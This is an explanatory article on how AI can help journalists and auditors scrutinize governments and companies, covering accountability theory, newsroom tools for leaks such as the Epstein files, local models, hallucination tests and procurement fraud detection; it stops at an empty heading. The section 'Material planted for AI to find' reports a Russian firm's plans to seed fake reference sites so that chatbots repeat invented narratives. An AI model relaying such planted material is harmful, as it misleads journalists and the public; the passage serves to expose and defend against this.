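# AI as a tool for scrutinizing powerful institutions and countering concentrated power

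## What scrutiny of powerful institutions requires

Scrutiny of powerful institutions means finding out what governments, companies and other large organizations do, and making them answer for it. This work is done by journalists, auditors, courts, parliamentary committees, campaign groups and, occasionally, bystanders with cameras. Artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly served the institutions instead. Police forces use it to recognize faces, employers to monitor staff, and online platforms to profile their users. But software that can sort a population's records can also sort a ministry's invoices, and several engineers and political writers now argue that citizens should use AI to scrutinize these institutions. How far that could go depends on what scrutiny consists of, which scholars of government were studying well before AI was involved.

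### Accountability and concentrated power

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability narrowly. An official or institution is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and when it may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences may be a fine, a prison sentence, a lost post or a ruined reputation. They need not actually follow, but the possibility that they could distinguishes accountability from merely supplying information.

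On this definition, an agency can publish every document it holds and still be unaccountable if no particular person or body has the standing to question it. The people who expose a failing often cannot punish it. Audit offices and ombudsmen typically find waste and recommend a remedy, then depend on a parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency.

Concentrated power is control over major political or economic decisions by a few people whom others cannot effectively check. A large ministry that answers to a working parliament and an independent court is powerful, but its power is not concentrated in this sense, because others can stop its minister. In *Infotopia*, the political scientist Archon Fung (2013) uses the term "domination risk" for the closely related danger that people live under rules they did not choose and that do not serve them. The extreme case is an AI-enabled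 coup, in which a small group seizes power by relying on AI to do what once needed many cooperating people.

### Watching from below

*Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) describes the recording or monitoring of those in authority by the people subject to it. The term replaces the "sur" ("above") in surveillance with "sous", French for "below". Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto, built wearable computers with cameras, and in 2001 he and his students wore them through the streets, shops and malls of a large Canadian city. Some of the cameras were obvious and some hidden, and in several performances the group showed the footage to the people in it. Passers-by mostly did not mind, but guards and shop staff mostly did, and they objected most strongly in places with the most surveillance cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellers. They objected less when the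 wearer could claim that an employer required the camera or that it would not come off. It was hard to establish who was responsible for the shops' own cameras, because managers referred to head office and head offices referred to their insurers.

These were street performances in one city, not controlled experiments. In the best-known case that Mann and his co-authors cite, George Holliday, a Los Angeles resident, happened to videotape police officers beating Rodney King. The uproar led to the officers' trial. A state jury convicted none of them, though a federal jury later convicted two. Mann and his co-authors end with the worry that if everybody records everything, the result may only serve whoever already holds power.

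The science-fiction writer David Brin had been more hopeful five years earlier. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society*, he describes two cities with a camera on every lamp post. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters, and an officer arresting a shoplifter takes care because she knows that strangers may be watching. Brin thought that no law would keep the cameras away, so the only remaining question was who could look through them. He also did not expect secrecy to protect ordinary people, since the rich, the police and a technical elite would always have better surveillance devices.

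The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Privacy and Power* (2008), replied that letting each side watch the other does not remove an imbalance of power. A police officer who learns your name can search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list, but you can do very little with the officer's name. Schneier argued that the more power a party already has, the more it gains from each new fact. Still, he did not oppose recording officials. He cites, for example, a seventeen-year-old suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on a music player. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned the suspect. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered the suspect a shorter sentence, and the detective faced perjury charges. Brin and Schneier therefore agree about recording police interrogations, but disagree about what ordinary people get in return for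 their own lost privacy. Fung does not ask individuals to make that trade, because he holds that they have a vital interest in privacy and organizations do not.

### Five steps, and a road

Suppose a county pays a contractor $6 million to resurface 20 kilometres of road. The contractor resurfaces 14, bills for all 20, and gives $200,000 to the official who signs the inspection certificate. The county has lost $1.8 million. Five things have to happen before anyone is held responsible for the loss.

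Somebody outside the department must first get the contract, invoices and certificates. If the department refuses, citing commercial confidentiality, the scrutiny ends there. If it hands over 40,000 scanned pages on every road job of the past ten years, somebody must search them for wrongdoing, perhaps a certificate dated before the asphalt was delivered. The date may be a typing error, and the last six kilometres may belong to another contract, so somebody must also inspect the road and ask the contractor for an explanation. A false accusation can ruin the accuser instead of the official. The public must then learn of the finding, and they won't if the local newspaper has closed and the report is on a website with forty readers. Finally, somebody must impose a consequence. If the prosecutor owes his job to the head of the county, who faces no opponent at the next election, the contractor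 will still get the next job even if every resident knows about the missing six kilometres.

Scholars of government divide the process along similar lines. The political scientist Johan Olsen, in a passage that *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, lists establishing facts, assigning responsibility, judging conduct against a standard and having the capacity to sanction it. Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption*, keep apart three words that people often use as one. Transparency means that the information is there for anyone who looks. Publicity means that a broad audience has taken it in, and accountability that somebody pays a price. They write the official's choice as an inequality. In simplified notation, a rational official takes the bribe if

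B > P × C

where B is the gain from the corrupt act, P is the probability of having to answer for it, and C is what answering for it would cost.

P is the product of the five steps' chances of success, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose each chance is 60 percent and punishment would cost the road official the equivalent of $1 million. P is then 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 percent, and the expected cost is about $78,000, so the $200,000 bribe is worth taking. If a new tool made finding certain, P would rise to 13 percent and the bribe would still be worth taking. If verification also became certain, P would rise to just under 22 percent and the expected cost to $216,000, barely enough to deter the official. If the department then granted half as many requests for records, the expected cost would fall to $108,000. These numbers are made up, but whatever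 the numbers, P is zero if any step has no chance of success. In a study of 107 countries, Lindstedt and Naurin found that press freedom was associated with much less corruption mainly where elections were free and people were educated. However, Schnell's *To Know Is To Act* (2023) found that citizens react to news of corruption even where institutions are weak.

Fung proposes four principles of democratic transparency that a society would need to follow for such steps to succeed. Availability means that information people need to protect their vital interests should be public by default, whether a government or a company holds it. Proportionality means that an organization should disclose more the more it threatens those interests. Accessibility means that people can understand the information, as diners in Los Angeles County can when restaurants post hygiene grades of A, B or C near the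 entrance. Actionability means that people can act on it. A voter who learns who finances a member of the US Congress gains little if no serious rival is standing, and incumbents there typically win re-election more than 90 percent of the time. Proportionality bears most directly on concentrated power because it directs effort towards the organizations that could do the most harm, rather than those that publish the data that is easiest to use.

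### Why there has been so little of it

Legal access to government records has widened. Fung counts five countries with national freedom of information laws in 1980 and 93 in 2012. But someone still has to request the records and make sense of them, and reading them is slow. At two minutes a page, the 40,000 pages in the road case would take one person about eight months to read full-time.

The benefit of those eight months is spread thinly across everybody. In a county of 300,000 people, the missing $1.8 million comes to $6 each. No resident will give up most of a year to recover $6, and each would rather somebody else did it, which economists call free riding. Fung therefore expects professional organizations, more than individual citizens, to do the watching where the harm is political domination or pollution. These organizations are short of money. The blogger Bhuvan notes in *AI Makes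 the World More Legible* (2026) that roughly a third of American newspapers have shut since 2005. In *AI and countervailing power in the UK*, Ibison reports that people from civil society described funding as scarce and uncoordinated, and said it set groups competing with one another, at a November 2024 workshop held by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity.

The institution's own staff control the evidence because they write the records, choose the format and know which files matter. Officials can delay a request or cite national security, as Brin observed. Companies mostly fall outside freedom of information laws, and Ibison's participants complained that non-disclosure agreements keep whistleblowers quiet. Sometimes nobody collected the information in the first place, and Fung points out that a right to see government files doesn't help then.

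### What AI makes cheaper

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a passage. Training software adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve these predictions, and further training makes the model follow instructions. The finished model can read, classify, summarize and write text, so a user can ask in plain words for every certificate that predates the delivery of materials. Many models also accept images, so a user can provide a scanned invoice and ask for the figures as a table. The model answers with its best continuation of the request, which is sometimes made up. This is called hallucination, and *What's Software 3.0*, an article on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, lists it with memory loss as a basic weakness.

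Engineers train an image classifier on thousands of pictures that people have labeled, for example as "asphalt" or "gravel", until it can give a new picture a score for each label. The user picks the score above which the program flags a picture. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false positives, which are pictures flagged wrongly. When wrongdoing is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases. Suppose that a government has paid for asphalt on 10,000 stretches of road and that 100 of them are still gravel. A classifier that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest produces 585 flags, of which 495 are false. Its precision, meaning the share of flagged cases that are correct, is about 15 percent. Someone still has to check the flagged stretches, but there are 585 of them rather than 10,000.

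AI saves the most work at the finding step. Bhuvan describes Indian companies that file their accounts as scans of paper, and Indian state budgets that few people ever examined, and reports that small teams and even individual amateurs now use models to turn such material into usable text and tables. AI helps only partly with verification. Software can compare an invoice with a certificate or a satellite picture, and using a second model to check the first, as Bhuvan suggests, will catch some misreadings. But the certificate in the road case is false, and a second model won't detect that by confirming that the first read it correctly. Somebody has to visit the road and question the contractor. A model can also draft and translate the article that publicizes the finding, but it can't ensure that anyone reads it. Nor does it give its user a legal right to the department's files or the power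 to fine the contractor or dismiss the official.

### Outsiders or incumbents

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, expects cheap analysis to favour outsiders. Technologies such as computers and satellite positioning reached governments and companies first and individuals last. In *Power to the people* (2025), Karpathy argued that language models have reversed this order and bring ordinary people the larger benefit. He applied the idea to government in an April 2026 post, reported in Blockchain News' *AI Accountability Breakthrough* (2026). States have long made their populations "legible", a term from James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how fixed surnames, maps and uniform measures let officials count and tax people. Karpathy argues that AI lets society do the same to the state, because accountability has been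 limited more by the capacity to process records than by access to them. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* goes further and describes a future in which everyone has access to superhuman political analysis, if people shape the technology well. These ideas are worth taking seriously because a ministry could always afford a hundred analysts, unlike a village newspaper, so the same cheap tool changes the newspaper's position far more.

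Those who expect AI to favour incumbents point to the data and computing power that analysis needs. Ibison describes a few large technology firms that dominate both and also decide what outsiders may learn about their systems. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) likens current AI to the large, expensive IBM mainframes of the 1960s, and sees a poor outlook for decentralization as restrictions on closed models grow and the United States falls behind in open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Bhuvan is less worried, because reading a budget does not require the best model and, on some estimates, open models trail the best by less than a year. Schneier's exponent, however, applies whatever the price of the model. A tax authority that can already search every bank account gains more from a better search tool than a citizen who can search only what the authority publishes.

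Much of the disagreement is about Karpathy's premise about what prevents scrutiny. When records are public but unread, as with the Indian state budgets, AI removes the obstacle by reading them with little effort, but it can't do this when a department or company withholds the records.

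## Searching leaks and public records with language models

In 2015 an anonymous source gave the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the internal files of Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The leak, known as the Panama Papers, contained 11.5 million documents, far more than one newspaper could read, so the paper shared it with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). ICIJ staff turned the scans into text and built a searchable database. Hundreds of reporters in dozens of countries searched it for the names of politicians, officials and business people. They published together in April 2016, and Iceland's prime minister stepped down within days.

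Keyword search finds only the terms a reporter thinks to type. ICIJ ran into this limit in its 2018 Implant Files investigation, which drew on more than eight million reports of harm linked to medical devices. Many of the reports described a death indirectly, for example as "the patient expired". ICIJ trained a program to recognize such phrases, compared the results with the manufacturers' own labels for the reports, and found over 2,100 deaths that the labels had obscured, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *Leveraging AI and Technology to Investigate Power*. Journalists checked each one. The project needed programmers and a set of labeled examples, whereas a reporter using a language model can often describe the kind of passage to look for.

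### From scanned page to published claim

Suppose the county in the road example hands over its 40,000 scanned pages. A scan is a picture, so software must first turn it into text, a step called optical character recognition (OCR). The software may read $200,000 as $20,000, skip a handwritten date or run two columns of a table together. Engineers usually score it by the share of characters or words it gets wrong, which is a poor measure of the damage, because one wrong digit on a page of 2,000 characters hardly changes the score. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), a test on 11 difficult kinds of document, found that text with few wrong characters could still make later searches fail. When this happens, the misread certificate is missing from the search results and nobody gets a warning.

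Next, a program extracts names, dates and sums and puts them into a table, with one row for each certificate. It may merge two people who share a name, list one person twice because of a spelling difference, or copy a sum from the wrong line. When extraction works, it can save a reporter a daily chore. A writer for the *Columbia Journalism Review* trained a model to pick names out of court records, and every hour the bot sends a reporter a sorted list of search warrants that may be worth reading. But a general-purpose model isn't always the best tool. According to GIJN's *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing*, the Californian newsroom CalMatters found that generative AI could not reliably extract data from disclosure forms and went back to PDF Plumber, a free conventional program written by a journalist.

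A model can also classify each document, for example as an invoice, a complaint or an inspection certificate. False positives waste the reporter's time, but wrongly rejected documents do more harm because nobody plans to read them. The only way to estimate how many documents the model wrongly rejected is to read a random sample of all those it rejected.

To answer questions in plain words, many tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model first fetches passages from the collection and then answers from them. Software cuts the documents into short passages, and a model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and ranks the passages by

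similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

where q is the question's list, p is the passage's list, and a score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The language model then receives the best-ranked passages, perhaps twenty of them, with an instruction to answer from these alone. A search for bribes can in this way turn up an email about "the holiday we discussed". If the decisive passage ranks twenty-first, however, the model never sees it. The method is also a poor fit for questions about every document. If the county has 600 certificates and the reporter wants all those that predate the asphalt, twenty passages won't settle it, whereas the table of extracted dates might.

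Each sentence of a model's answer should link to the page it came from. Maltezos, Kyrychenko and Knuutila (2025), in *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, interviewed twelve journalists, most covering the war in Ukraine, and none wanted a tool without links to the original posts. A link may still lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence. Software can test for this, but imperfectly. *AtomCite* (2026) reports that its checker judged about 95 percent of citations correctly on one set of documents, but about 87 percent on another, which had longer documents and a mix of scanned and digital pages.

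Finally, the reporter opens the page, reads the material around it, looks for an independent record and asks the people concerned, because a document can be false even when it has been read correctly, as with the road certificate. Reporters can fail at this step too, most easily by checking less carefully when the answer confirms a suspicion.

### Cheatsheet at The New York Times

Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, a *New York Times* reporter had 500 hours of leaked Zoom recordings from what Zach Seward, the paper's head of AI projects, called an election interference group. According to Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy*, Seward's team transcribed the recordings into five million words and searched them by meaning, because members of the group would not say outright that they were spreading misinformation. The story ran before the vote. The team then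 turned the method into Cheatsheet, a tool for the whole newsroom.

Cheatsheet looks like a spreadsheet. A reporter uploads material such as police records or council videos and applies a "recipe", a tested procedure for extracting quotations, translating, classifying or searching the web. The results appear in a new column. Reporters can chain recipes, for example to extract the text from protesters' posts and then translate it. Nguyen (2025) notes in *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* that the tool labels every AI-written column as a reminder to verify it. In one project, a reporter had the names of 10,000 people who had registered for a tax break in Puerto Rico. The software searched the web for each name, and a model checked the results for signs that interested the reporter. Seward said the sorting was not entirely accurate but gave the reporter a better order for calling people.

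*The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, an awards entry published by the Online News Association, lists larger projects. For a story about Donald Trump's age, reporters used Cheatsheet to score more than six million words of his speeches for rambling, fixation and profanity, then picked and vetted examples. The speeches were already public, so AI only made it practical to go through all of them. Other reporters used AI to map themes across 3,000 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, and to compare writing habits in hundreds of thousands of mailing-list posts in search of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. The entry is the Times's own account of its successes and includes no estimate of what the tool missed.

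### The Epstein files

A much larger set of records came out on January 30, 2026, when the US Justice Department released its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in jail in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. Congress had ordered the release by law. The department was weeks late and still withheld millions of files, according to CJR's *In DOJ’s Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* (2026). The release included roughly three million pages, which would take one person about fifty years of full-time work to read at two minutes a page.

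For *How The Times Is Digging Into Millions of Pages of Epstein Files*, Healy (2026) interviewed the people involved in the search. Before the Justice Department released the files, The Times had prepared a list of search terms and held weekly rehearsals with test documents. The department spread the files over more than 25,000 web pages, some links were broken, and files kept disappearing and reappearing. Engineers needed about ten hours to load most of the documents. In the meantime, Dylan Freedman, an editor on the AI team, used AI to write a program that copied the department's search results into spreadsheets with links to the sources. Two weeks later, about two dozen journalists had seen 2 to 3 percent of the material.

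*Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a reporter's question into database queries over the Epstein files, the paper's archive, and other outlets' headlines about Epstein. A reporter can type just a name and get back, with citations, what the files contain about that person and what nobody has yet reported. A prototype received its first question two days after the files were released, and the newsroom got access on February 9. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked 4,500 questions. At least 20 of the roughly 60 detailed reports the tool produced contributed to published articles, including ones on Epstein's Harvard connections and on his death. Nguyen and colleagues built the tool themselves and made no comparison with reporters working without it, so these figures don't show how much it helped.

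They did measure one component closely. To find out what is new, the Engine has to recognize repeated pages, and a method named Diff scores each pair of pages as

s = (s_text + s_vis + 1) / 3

where s_text measures how similar the wording is and s_vis how similar the pages look. A score of 0.92 or more counts as a duplicate. Two different days' entries on the same form, with a text score of 0.88 and a visual score of 0.90, would reach 0.93 and count as copies. After the rush, the team labeled a sample of 400 pairs by hand and estimated that Diff caught 86 percent of true duplicates, but that only 28 percent of the pages it flagged were duplicates. It had flagged about 630,000 pages, so some 450,000 of them were probably wrong.

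Nguyen and colleagues defend this low precision because many of the false matches are useful. Some are the same page with different redactions, where one version shows a name that the other hides. This is a good argument if a reporter sees both versions, but their published sample query excludes flagged pages from the Engine's search for new material, so it could discard the page a reporter would most want.

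Other newsrooms relied more on people who knew what to look for. Gretel Kahn of the Reuters Institute at Oxford spoke to editors at five of them. The BBC built its own database and divided the files by subject, with one team for the royal family and another for money. The *Miami Herald*, which had broken the Epstein story in 2018, loaded documents into Google's Pinpoint and the legal platform Everlaw. *How We Covered the Epstein Files* (Patel, 2026) describes how fourteen reporters at Harvard's student newspaper, the *Crimson*, split the work by storyline and drew up a list of search terms.

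A BBC listener made one of the most consequential finds by searching the files herself for initials, shortened names and places. She found an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein while he was a British trade envoy. Police arrested him on February 19 on suspicion of misconduct in public office. He has denied wrongdoing in his dealings with Epstein.

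### What turns a lead into a claim

A tool can be good enough to produce leads and nowhere near good enough to support published claims. Leads can be wrong nine times out of ten and still be worth having if checking them takes little effort, but a newspaper must be ready to defend in court what it publishes about a real person. Most of the newsroom rules follow from this difference. The Times told users of the Engine not to trust its statistics, to treat its reports as fallible, and to check every finding against the documents and add their own reporting. Most of the Engine's leads failed those checks.

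The difference matters a great deal with the Epstein files, because a person's name in them is not a sign of wrongdoing, as OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) notes. If an email mentions a meeting, a reporter may check flight logs for it. Some amateur projects skipped this checking. Jikipedia, a site built on Epstein's emails, publishes AI-written dossiers on the people in them. Some entries list laws that the person might have broken, according to The Daily Star's *AI wiki turns Epstein files into encyclopedia*. Because the site is presented as an encyclopedia, readers are likely to take such entries for findings, while a newsroom would treat them as tips.

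CalMatters deliberately keeps its model's story suggestions separate from what it publishes. Its Digital Democracy system records every word that California's state legislators speak in hearings, along with their votes and campaign donations, and a model suggests stories on a page that only journalists can open. The first suggestions were boring, so editors marked which ones were newsworthy and the team retrained the model. The model later flagged legislators who let controversial bills die by not voting, which spared them from voting "no" on the record. Reporters spent months investigating the pattern before they published.

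*AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026), a research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), concludes that AI mainly lets journalists handle more data and examine more complex systems. It found that AI does not replace the core functions of journalism, which it describes as "deeply human and context-dependent". At the Times and CalMatters, AI now does much of the first reading and sorting, while people still decide what matters, make the calls and answer for mistakes.

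CNTI also found that custom tools are more valuable than off-the-shelf ones because every investigation is different. For the same reason, a newsroom can't spread the cost of a custom tool over many stories. Language tools still work best in English. Most of the research comes from the United States and Europe, and much of it is by journalists and academics studying projects they took part in, so the conclusion about core functions is based more on experience than on measurement.

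### Keeping a confidential leak off the internet

The Epstein files were public, so the Times could safely load them into BigQuery, a Google database service. Uploading a leak to a commercial service is riskier when the source could lose a job or go to prison. The company then holds a copy, which a court may order it to hand over. Records of who searched for what can also be revealing. In *How to easily dig through the Epstein files yourself*, Micah Lee recommends Pinpoint only for material that its user doesn't mind sharing with Google. Investigating a technology company with its own product is also awkward. A local model avoids these problems because it runs on the newsroom's own computer, which doesn't need an internet connection.

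Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, tested whether small local models are good enough for two reporting tasks. To simulate learning about a new subject, they used 64 articles, papers and reports on AI and the environment. To simulate searching for story leads, they used 292 legal filings, permits, building designs and letters about Donald Trump's golf course near Aberdeen, Scotland, from a database of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

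The system works in five stages:

1. The model skims the documents and writes an outline of topics and gaps.
2. It plans five to seven lines of inquiry, with objectives and search terms.
3. It pursues each line separately, searching an index on the same computer, and writes a report in which every claim carries a key to the exact source passage.
4. A simple automated judge scores each report for relevance and coverage and drops the weak ones.
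5. The model merges the remaining reports into one brief.

A run took two to three hours on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory. The researchers tried versions of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 12, 14 and 20 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), respectively, and compressed them to fit in memory. They then checked each claim in the stage-three reports. For the severity index, they gave each invented claim 1 point if minor, 2 if major and 3 if critical, and averaged the reports' totals.

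| Model | Collection | Claims supported | Severity index | Invalid citations | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | AI and environment | 95% | 1.83 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | AI and environment | 100% | 8.57 | 10% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS | AI and environment | 92% | 22.50 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 | Trump golf course | 98% | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS | Trump golf course | 100% | 1.50 | 0% | 100% |

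Gemma has no result for the golf course because the computer ran out of memory at the outline stage. Qwen did well on both collections. GPT-OSS had a severity score of 22.5, which means an average of at least seven invented claims per report, even if every one was critical. Yet all of its citations were valid and 92 percent of its claims had support, so an editor who looked only at those two figures would have thought the reports sound. The model often referred to facts and documents that its search had never retrieved. Hagar and colleagues suspect that these came from its training data, which probably covered AI and the environment well but had much less on planning permits in Aberdeen. If they are right, models may invent less when searching leaks, since they have not trained on unpublished files, but the evidence comes from only one collection of each kind.

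Other failures came from the design. The system has no step for correcting errors in a report, so they pass into the final brief. Merging can also add errors. On the golf course collection, Qwen introduced two severe fabrications and an invalid citation at that stage. The searches concentrated on the main themes of building plans and permits and missed less typical material, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding leads. Text-recognition errors sometimes hid passages, though the models also extracted exact figures from badly garbled tables. When a search found nothing, Qwen and GPT-OSS reliably reported that.

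The researchers did not run a large commercial model on the same documents, so the study doesn't show how much quality a newsroom gives up by using a local model. Small models have less memory to work with and their results vary more from run to run, so Hagar and colleagues advise newsrooms to test them on their own material first. Newer small models probably do better than the three in the study. For a dangerous leak, though, the practical alternative to a local model may be keyword search, and even a mediocre model is an improvement on that.

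### Invented and misread facts

Many editors distrust these tools because language models make things up. George Zornick of the *Guardian* told the Reuters Institute that AI could misread context or overstate somebody's connection to Epstein, and he wants it used only as a starting point. In a small experiment in mid-2025, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos tested how often models do this when given documents (*Not Wrong, But Untrue*, 2025). They collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They then put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources, varying the number of documents. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 percent for ChatGPT and for Gemini, and 13 percent for NotebookLM.

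The sample was small, a single person judged the answers, and AI companies have since replaced the models, so the kinds of error are more informative than the percentages. The tools seldom invented a person or a number. Instead, they presented a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact, or asserted without evidence that a document was meant for lawyers. In one answer, ChatGPT presented the possible TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentioned. A fact-checker who confirms only names and figures will miss such errors. If a tool summarizing the Epstein files changed "a witness alleged that he was there" to "he was there", publishing that claim could be libel.

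The usual defence is that a reporter opens every cited page before publication. Hagar and colleagues reply that this checking may use up the time the tool saved. They may well be right for a few hundred documents, which a reporter could have read in full. Their objection is less convincing for three million pages. Even if each of the Engine's 60 detailed reports had cited 50 pages, a reporter would have had 3,000 pages to check, which would take about 100 hours at two minutes each.

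Checking citations does not, however, reveal pages that the tool failed to find. An AI search is therefore much better evidence that a document exists than that none does. Asked in February about evidence of a wider ring of abusers, Kirsten Danis, the Times's investigations editor, said that her team was not seeing proof of one and that it had gone through only a tiny fraction of the files. Repeating a question may also produce a different answer, so a newsroom that wants to defend a negative finding has to record exactly what it searched and how.

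### Material planted for AI to find

Propagandists can try to influence the answers journalists and the public get from AI tools by planting false material online. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), published by Bloomberg in June 2026, reports on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for spreading disinformation on the Kremlin's behalf. The files describe plans for fake reference sites, media outlets and think tanks that would influence search engines and chatbots. One proposal, dated less than two months before Armenia's June election, was for a copy of Wikipedia whose editors would track the most-read pages and insert their own narratives there. The copy would include invented crimes by a leading politician. A plan for Germany claimed 200,000 web pages and set a target of "training"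 six AI platforms a month with edited articles.

A link to the source gives little protection here, because the link would work and the model would quote the planted page accurately. One of the sites, for a supposed World Center for Strategic Studies, summarized a real paper presented at a French research institute and added a conclusion about a European crisis. A reader would have to open the original paper to notice that the conclusion is not in it.

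It is uncertain how well such efforts work. The leaked files are mostly plans and the agency's own boasts, and Baker and Bengani do not report any chatbot repeating the planted material. Armenia's prime minister, a frequent target of Russian false stories, won his election decisively, and a hosting company suspended three Wikipedia-style sites that Bloomberg had found. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the foundation that supports Wikipedia, doubted that a copy of the site could last without many editors. But *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, had already reported language models citing another Russian network. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that English-language chatbots might be able to guard against such material. She worried more about smaller languages, where companies may have too few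 specialists to spot it.

An investigation is most exposed to fakes when its tool searches the open web, as Cheatsheet did for the 10,000 names in Puerto Rico. A tool that searches only a fixed set of documents won't pick up a fake encyclopedia, but a leak can contain forgeries, and a model will summarize a forged memo as fluently as a real one. Fakes also circulate around genuine releases. When screenshots of supposed Epstein emails spread on social media, Zornick's team looked for the original in the released files.

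Baker and Bengani faced the same problem with their own leak, since most of the files had no company logo. European officials and researchers thought the files were genuine, partly because they resembled documents from the agency that had come out in 2024. Bloomberg also looked outside the leak, using old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the leaked screenshots had existed and that almost all of them had shared a single Russian address, which the documents also mention.

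## Auditing public spending and official records

Reporters can't count on leaks, but many governments now routinely publish their tenders, contracts and budgets. They spend much of their money through procurement, the purchase of goods, services and building work. *ALICE*, by Borges, Belga and two colleagues, puts procurement in Brazil at about R$633 billion (reais) a year, roughly a tenth of the economy. All four are auditors at the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the federal government's internal auditor. The CGU has about 1,157 auditing staff to monitor 13,000 purchases a month, and a conventional audit takes 400 days on average. Most purchases will never be audited, so the practical use of software is to choose which ones to audit.

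### How software flags a contract

The simplest programs apply rules of thumb that auditors can also use by hand. One rule flags tenders that attracted a single bidder, because the buyer may have written the specification to fit a friend's company. Another flags short deadlines. If a county gives companies five days to bid on building a bridge, only a company that knew in advance can prepare an offer. A third flags split contracts. If the law requires open competition above $50,000, an official can avoid it by buying $240,000 worth of gravel from the same supplier in five contracts of $48,000.

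All of these can have innocent explanations. There may be only one asphalt plant within 200 kilometres, or a flood may have left no time for a longer tender. A rule at least gives the official something definite to answer. But a corrupt official can also learn the rule and ask a second company to submit a bid meant to lose.

Anomaly detection needs no list of tricks. The program compares each contract with similar ones and flags those that stand out. In its simplest form it calculates

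z = (x − m) / s

where x is the contract's price, m is the average price of similar contracts, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely those prices vary. If resurfacing a kilometre of road costs $300,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $40,000, a contract at $420,000 per kilometre has a z of 3 and deserves a look. It may turn out to be a typing error or a mountain road. If every contractor in the region overcharges, the inflated price is the average and nothing stands out. The contractor who resurfaced only 14 kilometres would pass with a z of 0, because he billed $6 million for 20 kilometres and the certificate confirms all 20.

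A program can also learn from past cases. Its developers give it old records and the investigators' findings, and it learns which combinations of figures tend to accompany wrongdoing. The result depends heavily on how the investigators chose their cases. *Predicting politicians' misconduct*, for example, describes models trained on the Colombian inspector general's disciplinary prosecutions of mayors between 2008 and 2015. If prosecutors targeted some parties' mayors more than others, a model trained on their cases would learn to flag those parties' mayors more often too.

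The Ukrainian branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization, runs Dozorro, a website where companies and citizens report suspicious tenders from the state's electronic procurement system. In 2018, Dozorro added a model trained on experts' judgments of past tenders. The first results it announced were only additional suspicious tenders to investigate. Activists using the site have had tenders corrected or cancelled by writing to buyers and state auditors, but they were already doing so before the model was added.

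### Why most flagged contracts are clean

Suppose a government publishes 10,000 contracts, of which 100 are corrupt. A detector catches 80 percent of the corrupt ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 80 corrupt contracts and 495 clean ones, 575 in all, so its precision is about 14 percent. In general,

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where r is the share of corrupt contracts that the detector catches, f is the share of clean contracts that it flags, and b is the share of all contracts that are corrupt. Most of the flags are false for the same reason as with the gravel roads, since b is again only 0.01.

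This list is still very useful to an auditor. If she checked 575 contracts at random, she would expect to find about six corrupt ones, whereas the flagged 575 contain 80. Five auditors, each checking one contract a day, could finish the list in about 23 weeks, but they would need eight years to check all 10,000 contracts. If a flagged contract turns out to be clean, an auditor has lost a day and the official has had to answer a few questions.

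If a newspaper or campaign group published the same list and called every contract on it corrupt, it would wrongly accuse the people behind 495 of them, about six in every seven. For 95 percent of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,350 clean contracts. A contract's absence from the list doesn't show that it is clean, because the detector misses 20 of the corrupt ones.

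Precision also depends on how common corruption is where the detector is used. If half of all contracts were corrupt, about 94 percent of those the same detector flagged would be corrupt. A supplier may be able to advertise high precision only because it tested the detector where corruption was very common.

### Predicting corruption from Brazilian budgets

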